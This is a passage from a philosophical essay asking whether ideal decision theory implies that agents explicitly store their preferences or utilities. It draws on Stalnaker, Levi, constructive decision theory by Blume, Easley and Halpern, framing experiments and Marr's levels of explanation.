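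Even an ideal agent with unlimited computation has to store something that makes it prefer tea to coffee, because logic alone does not settle which is better. But the idealisation removes the best practical objection to storing preferences in giant tables, that they take up too much memory. The ideal theory therefore allows more ways of encoding preferences than the physical world does.

Real agents need time to compute. Suppose the agent with the shorter list takes a millisecond to follow each link from one meal to the next, so it needs about a second to compare the best meal with the worst. If a waiter wants an answer within half a second, the agent can only compare meals up to 500 places apart, or about 74% of the pairs. If it decides the rest by taking whichever meal the waiter mentioned first, its choices will depend on the order in which the waiter mentions them, and no utility function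 over meals will fit those choices. The agent with the longer list avoids this problem if it can find the right entry quickly.

The idealisation argument therefore fails for limited agents. How they store their preferences can affect what they choose, and their delays and mistakes can be evidence of how the preferences are stored. But that evidence might support a chain of comparisons or a set of shortcuts instead of stored utilities.

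### Logical omniscience

Philosophers call a similar idealisation about belief "logical omniscience". Standard models of rational belief describe a reasoner who believes everything that follows from what it believes. Probability theory likewise requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however hard it is to prove.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker held that believing something is roughly a matter of being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true. He took the content of a belief to be the set of possible situations in which it is true. Two sentences true in exactly the same situations therefore have the same content, and his theory does not distinguish a person who believes one from a person who believes the other.

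Ordinary people miss many consequences of their beliefs. Stalnaker explained this by proposing that beliefs are fragmented, so that someone may hold two beliefs in separate belief states and never combine them. He also pointed out that we cannot make sense of a deductively omniscient agent performing computation. Such an agent already has every answer it could work out. Stored items normally matter because some process has to find and combine them, so it is hard to see what difference their form could make to an agent that needs no such process.

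The standard models are commonly applied to people by interpreting the models as describing an ideal reasoner's explicit beliefs but only a real reasoner's implicit ones. *Logical Omnipotence and Two notions of Implicit Belief* argues that this strategy has serious problems as an account of how people ought to reason. The strategy is also only an interpretation of the models, whose equations would be the same if the ideal reasoner held most of its beliefs implicitly. The equations are therefore no evidence that ideal agents store their beliefs or preferences explicitly.

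### Levi on commitment and performance

The pragmatist philosopher Isaac Levi thought that models of ideal belief describe what people are committed to. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999), Levi imagines that Jones is certain that Bill is Joe's father, then learns that Joe is married to Sue. Jones is now committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked this out. When he does work it out, his commitments stay the same but he fulfils them better.

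Levi separates being committed to a belief from having the dispositions that go with it, such as being ready to say "yes" when asked. Having the dispositions is also different from showing them on some occasion. Nobody fulfils all their commitments, because people have limited memory and computing power, and emotions get in the way.

Levi thought that the same approach would work for value judgements. Someone who ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water is then committed to ranking tea above water, even if she has never compared the two. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, likens a commitment to a promise, although he notes differences. A tenant who promises to pay her rent on the first of every month has promised to pay it on 1 March 2031, but she need not have stored any thought about that date. If the ideal theory describes commitments, we shouldn't expect a stored item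 for each preference.

Olsson objects that a theory of commitments would be empty if taking on a commitment did not make people at least somewhat more likely to fulfil it. This seems right, so a person who takes on a commitment must usually change in some way that affects her later behaviour. But the change could be a new habit, a remembered rule or a stored value.

So claims about storage have to come from outside the axioms. There are four main ways to add them, some much better than others.

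### A narrower definition of preference

The simplest way to add a claim about storage to the ideal theory is to define "preference" so that an agent prefers tea to coffee only if it explicitly represents tea as better. Anyone is free to use the word this way, and the definition doesn't contradict the axioms.

Under this definition, the theorems apply to fewer agents. Averager works out its comparisons one at a time, so it would have very few preferences at any moment, and Balance might have none. Economists could no longer show that shoppers have preferences by fitting a utility function to their purchases, because the fit would not show whether the shoppers represent anything explicitly. The proofs also don't use the definition, since they need only a ranking.

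The main risk is that people will use "preference" in both senses at once. Someone might show that a company's decisions satisfy the axioms, conclude that the company has preferences, and then infer from the narrow definition that it must represent them somewhere, even though its decisions don't support that inference.

### A hypothesis about one kind of agent

A researcher can instead propose that a particular kind of agent stores values explicitly, for example that monkeys represent the values of the juices they are offered while they choose between them. The axioms do not support this claim, so it needs separate evidence from inside the animal, such as the recordings and stimulation experiments.

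The ideal theory still helps researchers work out what to look for. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, for instance, looked for neurons whose firing varied with the values they had calculated from the monkeys' choices.

Such a hypothesis has an advantage over a definition because it can be wrong, but it covers only the agents and situations that researchers have examined. Evidence about monkeys does not show that every agent with coherent preferences stores values, and finding an animal with coherent preferences but no stored values would not refute decision theory. Of the four additions, this is the easiest to justify.

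### What deliberation requires

One might also argue that agents need explicit preferences to guide themselves. Suppose someone ranks tea above coffee, coffee above water, and water above tea. To notice the cycle, she has to consider all three rankings together, so some process in her must read them. Plausibly, then, an agent that checks its preferences for consistency must explicitly represent at least the ones it is checking.

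It does not show that the agent stores them permanently. We could add a monitor to Balance that presents it with imaginary choices, records the answers and checks them for cycles. The recorded answers would be explicit representations, but the monitor could erase them afterwards without changing how the wires work. The answers would be comparisons, and the monitor would not need any utilities.

The argument applies to agents that might be inconsistent. An ideal agent has no preference cycles to find and, if Stalnaker is right, nothing to compute. If an agent needs explicit preferences to check and correct itself, that need comes from its limits, so we can't attribute it to an ideal agent.

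This is easy to miss because "rational decision making" has several meanings. Doyle (1998) notes in *Rational Decision Making* that the phrase can mean choosing in proper accordance with one's preferences and beliefs, or making decisions through reasoning, and calls these meanings "somewhat unrelated". Lookup chooses rationally in the first sense, the decision theorist's, without reasoning. This also fits Okasha's view that we need the behavioural reading to say how people ought to choose, since people can satisfy that reading however they reach their choices.

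Levi values the ideal models mainly as standards that people can use to improve their thinking. But in *Rationality and commitment* (1994), he argues that principles of rationality should put only weak constraints on the coherence of beliefs, values and choices, and he rejects attempts to derive substantial moral or theoretical conclusions from them. The claim that every rational agent stores its utilities would be such a conclusion.

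### Preferences between programs

The last option is to change what the preferences are about. Savage defined acts by their outcomes in each state of the world, but people facing real choices aren't given a list of states. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) therefore let the agent rank descriptions of what it might do, written in a simple programming language.

The language contains tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world, and primitive choices, such as buying 100 shares of IBM. It combines them with "if … then … else". With the test "it is raining" and the choices "order tea" and "order coffee", an agent might rank four programs like this:

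| Program, from best to worst | Expected utility if rain has probability 0.6, tea is worth 1 and coffee 0 | Expected utility if rain has probability 0.9, tea is worth 5 and coffee 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Order tea | 1 | 5 |
| If it is raining, order tea; otherwise order coffee | 0.6 | 4.8 |
| If it is raining, order coffee; otherwise order tea | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Order coffee | 0 | 3 |

The main axiom is cancellation. Whatever the weather, the programs "order tea" and "order coffee" produce one tea and one coffee between them, and so do "tea if it rains, otherwise coffee" and "coffee if it rains, otherwise tea". So if the agent ranks "order tea" at least as high as "tea if it rains, otherwise coffee", it must rank "coffee if it rains, otherwise tea" at least as high as "order coffee". The axiom places the same kind of requirement on longer lists of programs.

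Blume and colleagues prove that an agent's preferences satisfy a version of this axiom exactly when a theorist can construct states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities so that the agent ranks programs by expected utility. The states and outcomes are therefore part of the representation, as the probabilities and utilities are. If the agent can rank every pair of programs, each combination of answers to the tests can serve as a state, so ten yes-or-no tests give 1,024 states. If it can't, the theorist can treat the agent as uncertain about its own preferences and let each state also specify one way of completing the ranking.

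The representation is even less unique than Savage's. In the tea and coffee example, any probability of rain above one half fits the agent's preferences, with any utilities that put tea above coffee. The theorist also has some freedom over what counts as an outcome. If tea in the rain and tea in dry weather are different outcomes, ordinary expected utility can fit preferences that would otherwise require utilities to vary with the weather. Blume and colleagues accept that talk of beliefs and desires then makes sense only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

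The advantage of ranking descriptions is that an agent can treat two descriptions of the same thing differently. In a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some were told how many patients out of 100 would be alive after various periods, and others how many would be dead. The figures were equivalent, but 18% of those shown survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those shown deaths. For Doyle, an agent violates the ideal theory if it distinguishes between two statements of one alternative. In the program framework, this is a violation only if the agent accepts that "90 live" and "10 die" are equivalent.

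The framework also covers agents who miss purely logical equivalences. Suppose one voucher gives a free drink if the kettle works and there is milk, or if the canteen is open. Another gives a free drink unless the kettle is broken and the canteen is closed, or there is no milk and the canteen is closed. Both vouchers give a drink in exactly the same circumstances, but few people would see this at once. An agent who prefers one voucher to the other can still have an expected utility representation if the representation includes logically impossible states.

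This changes the ideal theory and brings it closer to what goes on in people's minds. If an agent ranks descriptions, something in it must be sensitive to how an option is worded. But the theorem does not require the agent to store utilities, or even the descriptions. The same-choices argument applies again, since a table with six entries could produce every choice between the four drinks programs.

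In an example from *Constructive Decision Theory*, an investor prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, and the shares to nothing. We can represent her with two equally likely states, one in which the shares are as good as $50,000 and one in which they are worthless. She has no way to express the thought that Google is a good investment. Another investor has the same preferences but considers whether Google is a good investment and can discuss it with other people. The same representation fits both investors, although only the second explicitly reasons about the question that separates the two states.

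*Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2021) extends the approach to the effects of actions. Its agent ranks actions of the form "make this sentence true", such as "make the minimum wage $15". The sentence doesn't specify what else would happen, and people disagree about whether businesses would close or jobs would disappear. The theorem represents the agent as moving from each state to the closest one in which the sentence is true, and it constructs the measure of closeness from the agent's preferences.

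Bjorndahl and Halpern mention the standard defence that decision theorists aim to represent an agent's decision-making mathematically, not to "duplicate" what happens in its head. They think this answers some worries, but they object to describing an agent's options in terms of states it may never have thought of. Their own result is still that the agent acts *as if* it fills in the details and then maximises expected utility. Blume and colleagues also say that representation theorems merely describe preferences with numbers, and that decision theorists do not claim otherwise. They hope that a realistic language will let theorists study limits on what an agent can express or work out. That hope is reasonable, but studying those limits is different from studying how the agent stores its preferences.

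### What an agent computes and how

The best argument for adding claims about storage is that a theory of agency should explain why agents act as they do. If someone walks to the canteen because she wants coffee, her desire seems to be part of what makes her go. A theory that describes only the pattern of her choices might fit Lookup equally well, even though no desire for coffee moves Lookup from one choice to the next. The ideal theory may therefore leave out what allows a preference to explain an action.

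How serious this omission is depends on what the theory is for. Levi thinks models of rational belief and desire are poor at predicting and explaining behaviour, so he would not be surprised by it. Doyle, however, says the ideal supports predictions that apply surprisingly widely in economics and other fields, although people rarely live up to it.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three kinds of explanation. We can explain what a system computes and why, what representations and steps it uses, or how its physical parts carry out those steps. A shop's till, for example, adds up prices. It might use decimal or binary digits, and gears or a chip. We only need to know that the till adds to explain why the total is the same whatever order the cashier scans the items in. To explain why it takes longer with larger numbers, or why it makes a particular mistake when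 a part breaks, we need to know its steps, and perhaps its parts.

Ideal decision theory is about what an agent computes and why. It can explain why a coherent agent refuses a series of trades that would lose it money, or why a gamble becomes more attractive as the chance of tea rises. Claims about storage concern the agent's representations and the steps of its computation. The ideal theory omits these, as the reply says, but it doesn't need them for its own purpose, just as a theory of addition doesn't need to describe the gears of an adding machine.

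The reply is strongest when we want to explain a single action by a desire that also affects other actions. Such explanations give a good reason to require that one inner state help cause many choices, which would exclude Lookup. They do not give a reason to require explicit storage, because Balance meets the requirement with its coffee wire, and structural realism allows the common cause to take many other forms.

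Marr's levels are not completely separate. If a calculation would take longer than the age of the universe, no real agent chooses by carrying it out, so facts about which steps are possible can refute a claim about what an agent computes. It is much harder to infer how an agent computes something from what it computes, because many different procedures can compute the same thing. Someone who knows only that a till always gives the right total can't tell whether it uses decimal or binary digits without opening it or testing how it behaves when something goes wrong.
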